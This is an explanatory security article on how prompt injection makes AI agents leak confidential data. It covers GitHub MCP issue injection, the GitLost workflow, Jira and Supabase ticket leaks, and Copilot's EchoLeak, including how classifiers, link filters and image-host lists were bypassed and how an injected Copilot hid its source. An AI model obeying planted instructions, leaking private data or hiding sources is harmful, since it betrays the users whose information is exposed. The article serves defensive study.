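# Sensitivity mixing: how prompt injection turns an AI agent's confidential reads into external writes

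## How a confidential read and an external write combine into a leak

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A tool is a function, such as one that reads a mailbox or posts a comment. People give agents access to private material and also let them act where outsiders can see the result. An attacker who gets such an agent to read their text may be able to steer it into copying the private material to a place where outsiders can see it. This is called exfiltration, which means moving data to someone who is not allowed to have it. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password, because the tools work as intended and the agent already has permission to use them.

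### Agents and planted instructions

A language model only produces text, so to act, it writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies parameters. *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary software around the model intercepts this request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from its full context, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and all the tool results so far. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, specifies how software describes tools and returns results, but it does not change how the model picks its next call.

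Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions that an attacker plants in content the model will read while doing someone else's task. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. An indirect attacker can work without interacting with the system directly, by putting text on a web page and waiting for a search to retrieve it, or by emailing someone whose assistant reads the inbox. A human reader may not notice the instructions. Greshake and colleagues found that invisible text on a web page could redirect Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so a filter has little to detect in the first one.

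### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers try to prevent prompt injection by training models to obey the user and treat everything else as information. They mark each stretch of text with its role (developer, user, tool result) and train the model to give some roles priority over others. But the model receives the markers and the text as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking.

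Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents in a slot that the database engine never treats as code. The software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection after this attack. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison misleads people about the cure. A language model has no equivalent slot, because it processes all text the same way, by predicting the next token. Training and marking can make an injection less likely to work, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

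In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the missing boundary inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained simple classifiers to recover the marker from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. The researchers then wrapped text from real users' messages in the marker for tool results. If the marker governed how the model represented the text, the classifiers should have identified it as a tool result. Across four open models, they instead gave a probability of 76% to 88% that it was user text, because the style of the writing affected the models' representation more than the marker did.

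This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, Ye and colleagues kept the injected command fixed and varied the framing around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time where it registered most. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not fully apply to the largest current systems. It does give a reason why models that resist familiar attacks can fall to a new phrasing, since a model can learn to recognise a known trick without learning to identify where text came from.

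Even if each prompt injection has a low chance of success, an attacker can send another email for free, so a designer has to assume that some injection will get through.

### What sensitivity mixing is

Sensitivity mixing means giving one agent a set of tools in which some read returns data more sensitive than the audience of some write may see. To make this exact, take a scale of sensitivity levels, say public < internal < confidential. For each tool $r$ that reads, let $s(r)$ be the highest level of data it can return. For each action $w$ that writes, let $a(w)$ be the highest level that everyone able to observe its effect may see. The agent mixes sensitivity if there is at least one read $r$ and one write $w$ with

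$$s(r) > a(w).$$

A private mailbox has $s$ = confidential, and a comment on a public page has $a$ = public. An agent with both tools meets the condition regardless of how it uses them.

In practice, it is hard to list all of an agent's external writes. An external write is any action whose effect an outsider can observe, and many such actions don't look like writing. A developer who lists only the tools with "send" or "post" in their names will miss some of them. For example, when a program loads an image from a web address, the owner of that address receives the request, and the address itself can carry data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) counts web requests, loaded images and even links offered for the user to click as ways to send data out.

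A write can leak data without reaching the general public. Copying a salary file into a company-wide channel satisfies the inequality, since confidential exceeds internal. But a single scale misses leaks between parties at the same level. If a law firm has confidential files for two clients, mailing one client's file to the other is a leak. Military models add categories to the levels, so a person may see a file only if they have a high enough clearance and every category the file carries. The condition for mixing is then that the write's audience lacks the clearance or a category needed for something the agent can read.

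Evertz and colleagues define a leak by what happens in a particular run. They hide a secret string where one tool can reach it, let the attacker plant text in another, and count a leak if the string appears in any message the attacker can observe. Sensitivity mixing instead describes what the tools make possible before any run begins, so an agent can mix sensitivity without ever leaking anything.

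Willison's lethal trifecta, the best-known description of the danger, consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Private data and external communication together are sensitivity mixing, and untrusted content is the attacker's way in. An agent that posts to a public site but reads only documents its own company wrote therefore mixes sensitivity without having the whole trifecta. It might still publish something by mistake, but an attacker has nowhere to plant instructions. This protection is fragile because company documents tend to accumulate text pasted from outside.

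Often one product supplies all three parts. An email tool reads private mail, receives messages from strangers and sends replies. The GitHub connection that exposed private repositories through a public issue in 2025 also combined all three. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, and reports that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that let data out. Someone who combines tools from different makers through MCP has no vendor to do this for them.

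### One assistant, four set-ups

A user with a private mailbox and an account on a public discussion page can give an AI assistant access to both, only one, or neither.

With neither tool, the assistant works from what the user enters. An injection can still arrive in text the user pastes from a website, and it may make the answer wrong or slanted. But the assistant can't leak the user's mail, because it can't read mail or send anything to an outsider.

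Suppose the assistant can only read the mailbox. An attacker's email still reaches the context with the rest of the mail, and the injected assistant may search every folder, but its only output is an answer on the user's screen. That answer can still do harm. Greshake and colleagues describe models that give false summaries of other people's emails, hide particular facts or sources, and recommend fraudulent websites as trustworthy. A user who believes a false summary may pay the wrong invoice. But the mail does not leak unless the screen loads images from addresses the model has written or offers links with data packed into them, either of which gives the assistant an external write.

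An assistant that can read and comment on the public page but has no access to the mailbox can do serious harm, but it can't leak the user's mail, because the mail never enters its context. If another visitor's comment contains an injection, the assistant may post abuse or false claims under its user's name, or delete or overwrite other entries if it has editing rights. It may also post a copy of the injection for the next person's assistant to read, much as a computer worm spreads.

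With both tools, the leak needs only a few ordinary steps:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The assistant calls the mailbox tool, and the attacker's text enters the context with everything else.
4. The model treats that text as part of its task and searches the mailbox for a draft contract.
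5. The assistant posts the contract's terms as a comment on the public page.
6. The attacker opens the page and reads them.

The attacker could also plant the text on the public page and wait for the assistant to read the comments. The injection can arrive through either tool, as long as the agent has both.

Evertz and colleagues tested a similar chain, in which the attack entered through Gmail and aimed to send out, also through Gmail, a four-digit password stored in a Google Drive document. The agent had instructions to keep passwords secret. They ran the attack 100 times on each of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and it failed once per model, both times because the agent used a tool incorrectly. Those models are now small and old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones, but the path from one tool to the other is the same.

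Neither confidential reads nor external writes alone can carry confidential data to an outsider, provided the context starts with nothing confidential in it and the list of external writes is complete. The first condition fails if the developer's instructions contain a secret, the user has pasted in a sensitive file, or the context includes confidential notes from an earlier session. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't help if they share a memory, because the agent that reads the mail can save it where the agent that posts comments will find it. An injected agent with only one of the two capabilities can also still mislead its user or damage records.

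### Twenty tools, a hundred pairs

Organisations usually approve tools one at a time. One reviewer correctly approves the mailbox reader because it shows users only their own mail, and another correctly approves the comment tool because it posts only under the user's own account.

If each tool is reviewed separately, an agent with ten tools that read and ten that write needs 20 reviews. Those reviews cover none of the 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a read and a write that data can pass through. Adding an eleventh writing tool requires one more review and creates ten more pairs. If four of the original reads are confidential and six of the original writes are external, confidential data can leak through 24 of the 100 pairs.

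*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) counts these combinations in a realistic catalogue of 32 tools, which form 992 ordered pairs. The tools share 16 security policies, which form 120 pairs. In 51 of these, data above the public level would sit in the same session as a tool able to send it outside the organisation. The proportion depends on which tools are in the catalogue, but each of the 16 policies is acceptable by itself. Schneider and colleagues also cite a study by Wu and colleagues of 20 open-source agent applications, in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when more than one tool was involved.

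Reviewing tools in pairs also misses some conflicts. Schneider and colleagues give an example with three network zones, A, B and C. One tool may run in A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two of these tools share a zone, but no zone allows all three.

Sensitivity mixing is easy to check for. If any read is more sensitive than any write's audience is privileged to see, then the most sensitive read exceeds the write with the least privileged audience. Someone who has rated all 20 tools therefore only needs to compare the highest $s(r)$ with the lowest $a(w)$. Reviews miss the problem because the comparison involves more than one tool, so nobody is responsible for making it. A user who later adds another connector won't make it either.

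### Why every call passes its check

For each operation, access control checks whether the caller may perform it on the object in question. Every step in the chain from the mailbox to the public page passes this check, so the log shows three authorised operations. The assistant, using its user's credentials, first asks to list the inbox and then to search the same mailbox for a contract, both of which the user may do. It then asks to post a comment on the public page, where the user has an account.

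The leak occurs because the text of the comment written in one call came from the mail read in another. An access check can't detect this because it compares only a caller, an operation and an object, not where the words in a parameter came from. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that access control does not directly enforce a policy about where information ends up. Information-flow control does so by governing where data may go after a program has read it. Schneider and colleagues find that many agent frameworks authorise individual calls but largely omit any check on the chain of calls.

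Scanning the outgoing comment for secrets is only a partial defence. A filter can catch a password copied character for character, but a model can also paraphrase, summarise or translate what it has read, and the filter then has to detect the same information in different words.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, written by Norm Hardy in 1988, describes how a company that sold time on shared computers lost its billing records. Customers could run the company's compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler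 had permission to write there and allowed it, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its operators and its customer, and could not mark which one it was using for a given request. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but became wrong when the operators added a permission for an unrelated purpose. The same thing happens to a mail assistant when its user adds a comment tool.

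Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. This works because the program can always trace each token to whoever supplied it. An agent is harder to protect this way because its user is allowed to read the mailbox and to post comments, so both calls are authorized. The attacker supplies only the instruction to connect them, and the model cannot reliably trace that instruction to the attacker. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

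David C relays a simple rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This would stop the leak, but the assistant would lose access to the mailbox whenever it opened a message from someone new.

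### The rule against writing down

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force needed computers that could hold secret and unclassified files together, and D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation built a mathematical model of how to do it. Their model included the *-property, pronounced "star property" and better known as the rule against writing down. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) explains that a program able to read a secret file and write to an unclassified one at the same time could copy from the first into the second. The unclassified file would then hold secret contents, while the system's records still listed it as unclassified. The system must therefore refuse that combination of access, even without evidence that the program copied anything.

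In Bell's version each program has a current level $c$. Leaving categories aside, it may read files at or below $c$, add to files at or above $c$ without reading them, and both read and change files exactly at $c$. For any file $r$ it reads and any file $w$ it writes,

$$\text{level}(r) \le c \le \text{level}(w).$$

Bell's rule allows information only to stay at its level or move up. An agent has sensitivity mixing when its tools let it break this rule, where the level of a write depends on who can read it rather than on the level of a file. Under the rule, the mail assistant could have permission to read the mailbox or to comment on the public page, but not both at once.

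Bell's 1974 report also added an exemption for trusted programs. Bell argued that some programs will never mix information of different levels, and that the system may excuse them from the rule once someone has demonstrated this. An agent that reads strangers' text is a poor candidate because that text partly determines its behaviour. Schneider and colleagues, who adapt the Bell-LaPadula levels to agents, drop the exemption and treat the agent as an untrusted caller.

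The rule needs one more change to work for agents. Bell's checks apply to the files a program currently has open, and a program may lower its current level after closing the secret ones. But an agent that has finished with the mailbox still has the mail in its context. Schneider and colleagues therefore keep a high-water mark for the session, which rises to the level of the most sensitive data the agent has read and never falls.

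This closes the path from the mailbox to the public page, but an assistant that has opened one confidential message then cannot comment in public for the rest of the session, even if the user only wants to announce the date of a meeting. Letting that date through requires declassification, an authorised lowering of its sensitivity, and a way to tell the date apart from the rest of the mail. FIDES and ChainCaps, two systems that label data and carry the labels through to the write, address this problem.

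## GitHub, 2025: a public issue that exposed private repositories

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which hold a project's files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has given access can read a private one. Any GitHub user can also post a bug report or a request for a change, called an issue, on a public repository. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs showed that one issue could make an AI agent publish material from the owner's private repositories.

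The agent used GitHub's official MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to agents as tools. GitHub advertises the server for browsing code "across any repository you have access to" and for managing issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files). A single connection can therefore let an agent make both confidential reads and external writes.

### The demonstration

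Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account. The account had a Pac-Man game in a public repository, and personal projects and information about the user in several private ones. Playing the attacker, the researchers opened an issue on the game's repository. In it, they complained that the game's author deserved more recognition, asked for the game's public introduction (its README file) to say more about the author and their other projects, and added that the author didn't care about privacy. All of this text was visible, and a person reading it would probably have found it odd.

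The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, then a new model, to look at the project's open issues. The agent read through them until it reached the planted one, fetched information from the private repositories, and opened a pull request that added it to the README. The pull request named a private project, Jupiter Star, and disclosed the user's salary and plan to move to South America. The information leaked without anyone accepting the change because, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes, everyone can see a pull request in a public repository.

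Every step used a permission that someone had validly granted:

| Step | Permission used | Why it was valid |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker opens an issue on the game | Posting issues in a public repository | GitHub gives this to all its users |
| The agent reads the open issues | Reading a public repository | Anyone may do this, and the user had asked for it |
| The agent reads the private repositories | Reading everything the user's account can read | The user owned them and had connected the agent with a credential that covered them |
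| The agent opens a pull request on the game | Proposing changes to a public repository | The user may do this, and the credential allowed it |
| The attacker reads the pull request | Viewing a public repository | Anyone may do this |

The third row shows the broadest grant. To run the server in 2025, a user created a personal access token, which works like a password but carries only the permissions the user chooses. GitHub's instructions told users to enable whatever permissions they felt "comfortable granting" their AI tools. Defra's *Official Technical Assessment*, an evaluation of the server for the UK government, warns that users habitually grant more than they need, and that the server's security depends entirely on the credentials it receives. But a broad token isn't necessarily careless, because a developer who wants help with private projects has to let the agent read them.

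Invariant published one successful run, which shows that a recent model with extensive safety training could follow a fairly crude injected request. It published no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would have worked. The agent ran in Claude Desktop, which asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users switch to "Always Allow".

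### Why a server patch was not enough

In the demonstration, the server let the user's agent read files and open a pull request. The user had permission to do both, so GitHub had no faulty access check to correct. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* observes that everything worked as designed. Invariant therefore called the problem architectural and argued that GitHub could not solve it by patching the server alone.

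That argument is slightly too strong for this attack, because the private read and the public write both passed through GitHub's server, which could in principle have blocked the write because of the read. But the server doesn't have access to the rest of the model's context. If the salary had come from a mailbox connected through another company's server, GitHub would have received only a pull request with a number in it. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison writes that his main worry had been users who combine several servers this way.

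Invariant calls such an attack a toxic agent flow, meaning a sequence of tool calls that an attacker triggers through indirect prompt injection to do harm, such as leaking data or running malicious code. Sensitivity mixing describes the tools an agent has, while a toxic flow is what an attacker makes the agent do with them. Invariant contrasts these flows with tool poisoning, in which the attacker has compromised a tool itself. Checking that every tool is genuine protects against tool poisoning but would not have helped here, because GitHub's tools were genuine and the attacker's text arrived as ordinary data. Snyk (2025) later applied the idea, under the name toxic flow analysis, to an attack that used a Jira support ticket to hijack the coding agent Cursor.

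An issue is an especially convenient place for an injection because people normally use issues to request work. A maintainer who tells an agent to deal with open issues wants it to act on what strangers have written, within limits that the maintainer rarely spells out. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) objects to the comparison with SQL injection on these grounds, because here the user's input "is intended as instruction".

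### One repository per session

Invariant proposed a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Software outside the model checks each tool call and blocks it if the owner or repository differs from the one in earlier calls. In the demonstration, reading the game's issues would have limited the session to the game's repository. The software would then have blocked the request to read Jupiter Star before any private text entered the context, whatever the planted issue said.

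The rule also blocks harmless work. A developer who changes a shared library often has to update the projects that use it, and an agent under this rule would need a new session for each project. The rule would even stop an agent from moving text between two public repositories, where there is nothing to leak.

The rule also has gaps. It compares the repository named in each call, but some searches return results from many repositories without naming any, so the rule has to handle those separately. A public repository can also contain private data. GitHub's documentation for its data labels, on pkg.go.dev, lists several kinds, including draft releases, unpublished security advisories and security alerts, and some of those alerts include the exposed password or key. If an injected agent read an unpublished advisory about a vulnerability in the Pac-Man game and posted it as a comment on the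 same project, the rule would allow both calls because they name the same repository. Only a token without access to advisories would prevent the leak.

DevClass notes that Invariant was promoting its own product for enforcing such rules, and that these tools are not a complete fix. The rule is simple enough for other software to enforce.

### Narrower credentials

GitHub can also issue a fine-grained token that covers a single repository. Soon after the demonstration, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, argued that such a token would have stopped the attack, which relied on the agent's access to the user's whole account. This is true of the attack as Invariant ran it. With a token for only the game's repository, the agent could still have read the planted issue and opened a pull request, but GitHub would have blocked it from reading Jupiter Star.

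A narrow token has an advantage over the session rule because GitHub checks it on every request, including searches. But the user has to choose its scope before the work starts. Someone with ten private projects must either manage several tokens or create one that covers them all, which would again expose every project. Invariant also calls token permissions rigid and recommends rules that adapt to what the agent is doing.

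Users can also remove tools. Since December 2025, GitHub (2025) has let them load individual tools instead of whole groups, and the server has a read-only mode. An agent that can only read files and pull requests can't publish anything through GitHub, though it might still do so through another connection. GitHub presented individual tool selection mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, since loading three to ten common tools uses 60% to 90% less space than the default set. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) added automatic filtering, which shows the agent only the tools its token permits and so doesn't protect someone whose token permits everything.

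### What a secret detector catches

In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls that involve public repositories. If the scanner detects a secret, the server blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. The user can override the block by following a link. The scan applies to the remote version of the server, which GitHub runs.

A secret in this sense is a credential. GitHub's current documentation gives tokens and keys as examples. Many credentials are easy to detect automatically because they have a fixed format, such as a known prefix followed by a set number of characters. If one of the private repositories had contained an access token and the agent had copied it into the pull request, the scanner could have stopped the call.

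It would have caught none of the items that Invariant reported:

- **The project name.** "Jupiter Star" is two ordinary words. They are sensitive only because the repository is private, and the words themselves don't reveal that.
- **The plan to move to South America.** This is a normal sentence, which the agent could also rephrase in any number of ways.
- **The salary.** A salary is just a number, and public repositories are full of numbers. A detector could look for a currency sign near the word "salary", but it would also flag public job advertisements.

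GitHub warns that the scanner "won't stop non-secret data leaks" or cover channels it doesn't scan. The scanner reduces the damage from an attack, since a stolen credential can open further systems, but it leaves most confidential material unprotected. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records, which can be confidential without containing any credential.

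### Lockdown mode

GitHub's next measures dealt with incoming content rather than the outgoing content that the scanner checks. In December 2025, GitHub's server began stripping hidden content from issues and pull requests by default, including invisible characters and text that a web page would not display. This helps against injections that a maintainer can't see, but it would not have affected Invariant's issue, which was plainly visible.

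The same release added an optional lockdown mode, which shows the agent only content written by people with push access (permission to change the repository's files directly). The tool that reads issues returns an error if a stranger wrote the issue, and the server filters out strangers' comments on a trusted person's issue. Private repositories work as before.

Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration, because the attacker had no push access. But the user had asked the agent to look at open issues, and on a public project many of those come from strangers, whose issues lockdown would also hide. DevClass raised this objection in May 2025, when the filter was only a suggestion on the server's issue page, and called the filter "an interesting but crude solution". GitHub accepts the trade-off in its documentation for automated workflows, which lets maintainers turn lockdown off for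 certain tasks if the workflow has other safety controls. Issue triage is the first task listed. Invariant's user wanted something close to triage, so the people most exposed to the attack also have the most reason to leave lockdown off.

The mode can also block more than it should. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) tested it with the account of someone who was not a collaborator on the project. The server blocked a stranger's issue, as expected, but also one whose author appeared to be a maintainer. The error message suggests that the user's token wasn't allowed to look up who had push access, so the server blocked everything. This is the safer way to fail, but it makes lockdown impractical for anyone using an agent to study other people's projects.

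Lockdown also does not prevent sensitivity mixing. The agent can still read private repositories and write to public ones, so an attacker who takes over a trusted account or persuades a maintainer to paste in malicious text can trigger the same leak.

### Labels for what the agent has read

In 2026, GitHub started work on rules for the flow of information. The 18 May version of a component of its MCP server, documented in pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), labels the result of a tool call as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Issues are always untrusted, because their authors may be attackers. Files in a private repository are labelled private, and they are trusted because only collaborators can change them.

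In the Invariant case, the list of issues would be labelled "public, untrusted" and the contents of Jupiter Star "private, trusted". After reading both, the agent would hold private data and text from a possible attacker. A system that enforced the labels could then refuse a publicly visible pull request. It would treat anything the agent wrote after reading the private repository as private, so it wouldn't need to recognise that the text contained a salary.

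A search can return issues from public and private repositories together, but the result gets only one label. The first version of *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (gokhanarkan, 2026) labelled such a mixture public, so one public match would have marked everything else in the result as safe to publish. A colleague objected that a reader of the combined result must be allowed to see every private repository in it, and the final version labels the mixture private.

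A related change in the same week labelled the results of repository searches public even when they included private repositories, because the person searching could already see them. But permission for a user to read something is not permission for the user's agent to publish it. The change would have labelled the name Jupiter Star, one of the items that leaked in 2025, as public. Later documentation on pkg.go.dev applies the stricter rule to repository searches as well. It also explains that items in a mixed result aren't labelled separately because, once they share the agent's context, they can be copied anywhere together.

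The labels don't block anything by themselves. In May 2026 the server attached them only in an experimental mode, and according to the documentation, a separate service is meant to enforce them. This partly supports Invariant's argument, because GitHub's server can label its data by sensitivity, but a system that monitors the agent's other activity has to act on the labels.

### The same leak in an automated workflow

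GitHub also has a built-in feature, Agentic Workflows, that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) recognises that an injected agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments, and describes a container and a firewall that restrict the agent's connections. However, a firewall can't stop a leak through GitHub comments if the agent's job includes posting comments.

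GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes another layer, which hides from the agent content written by people the project has no reason to trust. It is more flexible than lockdown because a maintainer can approve a stranger's issue with a label or an emoji. According to GitHub, the filter shows only approved content by default in public repositories. But it covers every repository that the workflow's token can reach unless the maintainer narrows it, and GitHub's *Example* advises narrowing it to prevent unnecessary reads across repositories. GitHub Next states that the system tracks the movement of private data but does not yet control it, so the system can't prevent leaks from one repository to another.

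In July 2026, Levi reported such a leak in *GitLost*. Levi's colleagues at the security company Noma tested a workflow that ran when someone was assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's other repositories, public and private, and post a comment in reply. They opened an issue written to look like a request from a sales executive. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the agent then posted the README of a private repository as a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but the testers got past them by adding one ordinary linking word to the request.

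Noma proposed adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added it. Like the 2025 set-up, the workflow took in a stranger's issue, used a credential that reached private repositories, and posted a public reply. Limiting that credential to the repository where the issue appeared would have stopped both attacks.

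### When the data returns through the ticket

In two other demonstrations from mid-2025, the attacker and the company already shared a private channel: support tickets. Customers write these tickets and can read them later, so an agent that replies to one is writing to an outsider, even though the public never sees the ticket.

The security company Cato Networks published the first in June. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, planted instructions in a ticket and submitted it through Jira Service Management, a help-desk product from the software company Atlassian. A support engineer then processed the ticket with an AI model connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The model followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions, read internal data that the ticket's submitter should not have seen, and wrote it into the ticket. The attacker never had access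 to the MCP server and relied on the engineer's routine use of it.

Atlassian had said its server kept data secure and within permissions, a promise Willison compares with the attack in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*. The attack did stay within permissions, because the engineer was allowed to read the data and answer the ticket. Atlassian now tells customers that using MCP clients is their own choice, and recommends giving agents minimal access and having a person approve any action that changes data. Cato suggests blocking or flagging tool calls that create, add or edit, which its own product can do. Blocking them would stop this leak but also prevent the agent from answering customers.

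A group called General Analysis produced the second demonstration, which involved the database provider Supabase. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison (2025) describes a developer who asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions for the agent to read a table of private access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer can't read that table, but the agent can because it connects with an administrative role exempt from the database's row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user may see.

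Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak through MCP and that row-level security remained in force, but conceded that the connection in this case had higher privileges. The two accounts are compatible because the security rules worked but did not apply to the role the agent was using.

Some of GitHub's remedies would work differently in the Supabase case. Supabase lets users restrict an agent to one project, much like a token for one repository, but this would not have separated the tickets from the private tokens because both were in the same database. A secret detector was useless against a leaked salary but would have had a better chance of catching access tokens, at least those in a format it recognised. Read-only mode, which Supabase already recommended in its documentation, would have prevented the agent from writing to the ticket.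 Willison notes that this setting removes one part of the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data to the attacker, but he still sees an enormous risk in connecting an agent to the database. Supabase agrees that injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode. An agent that can't write to the database may still be able to send data out through another tool.

Supabase first tried to make the model more resistant to injection by wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any instructions inside them. It tested the wrapper on weaker models, which are more susceptible to injection. A Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News that the demonstrated attacks stopped working after this, but that prompt injection remained unsolved. By September 2025 the company had concluded that such guardrails reduced the risk without removing it, and it advised against ever connecting an agent directly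 to production data, the live records of real customers. An agent working on a test database with invented customers can still follow a planted instruction, but it has no confidential data to put in the ticket.

That advice suits a developer building an application, but it doesn't help Cato's support engineer, who needs real customer data to answer tickets. The engineer's agent could follow the rule that David C relays and use only the permissions of the customer who wrote the ticket. It would then have no internal data to leak, but it could no longer consult the internal notes that a human engineer would use.

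## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025–2026: leaks through images, links and files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Before it answers an employee's question, it searches the material that the employee is allowed to see, including email, Teams chats, files in OneDrive (personal storage) and documents on SharePoint (a company's internal sites). Unlike the agents in the GitHub and support-ticket cases, Copilot's chat in early 2025 had no tool for writing where an attacker could look. It answered employees on their own screens, and outsiders could not log in. Researchers still got data out of it, and have found new ways to do so after each of Microsoft's repairs.

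### EchoLeak: an email that nobody has to open

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found the EchoLeak attack in January 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. Fortune (2025) described it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, one that doesn't require the victim to click on anything or open a message. Its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711, and SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

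The attack, which Ravia (2025) describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, has four steps:

1. The attacker emails an employee a message that contains instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot's search retrieves part of the email along with other material.
3. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
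4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

The confidential read was Copilot's normal search, which the employee had asked for. The external write was the request for the image. Anything in the context could leak, including the earlier conversation and any files Copilot had fetched.

The second step depends on the search retrieving the attacker's email. Many such systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then retrieve the passages closest in meaning to the question. A short email is close to only a few questions, so Aim Labs sent a very long one, which a search system would split into passages. Each part had a heading on a common office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, with the same instructions underneath. Ravia calls this RAG spraying, after retrieval-augmented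 generation, the term for answering from retrieved documents. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked, but the email came up in response to questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate.

### How the classifier failed

Microsoft had several barriers in place. The first was a classifier, a model that is supposed to block prompt injections before they reach Copilot. Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as if its instructions were for the employee, without mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot.

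Like GitHub issues, business emails are full of genuine requests, and an injection can be worded the same way, so a classifier that sees only the text has little basis for telling them apart. Ravia considers detection difficult but not impossible, and attributes the difficulty to a shortage of realistic training examples, since an injection can be about any topic and in any tone or language. Experiments measuring how often such detectors fail have found similar weaknesses.

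The attacker also asked the email's "recipient" never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons. Copilot normally lists its sources, but it left out the email, so the employee had no sign that a stranger's message had affected the answer.

### How the link filter failed

Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a notation that the web page converts into headings, links and images. Before showing an answer, Copilot removed links to outside websites. This should have stopped the attacker from getting the employee to click a link with private data in its address.

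The filter recognised the usual Markdown notation for a link, in which the address comes right after the clickable text. But Markdown also lets a writer put the address elsewhere and refer to it by a name, like a footnote. The filter missed this form, while the page displayed it as a working link, and the attacker needed only one such mismatch. Checking links after the page had converted them would have avoided this gap, because both notations produce the same link.

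Unlike a link, an image needs no click, because the browser requests it as soon as the page displays it. Markdown's notation for images is almost the same as for links, and the filter had the same gap for images.

### How the list of image hosts failed

The last barrier was the content security policy that Copilot's website sent to the browser. It included a list of the only hosts (named servers) from which the page could load images. The browser enforces this list whatever the model writes, so a cleverly worded injection can't get around it. The list had about thirty entries, mostly Microsoft's own services, and did not include the attacker's server.

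However, some permitted services fetch pages from elsewhere at a visitor's request. Aim Labs first found such a feature in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The researchers then found one in Teams without that condition. The image's address pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address and the stolen data. The browser sent the request because Teams was a permitted host. The Teams server then contacted the attacker's server, and the browser's list couldn't block that request because it didn't come from the browser.

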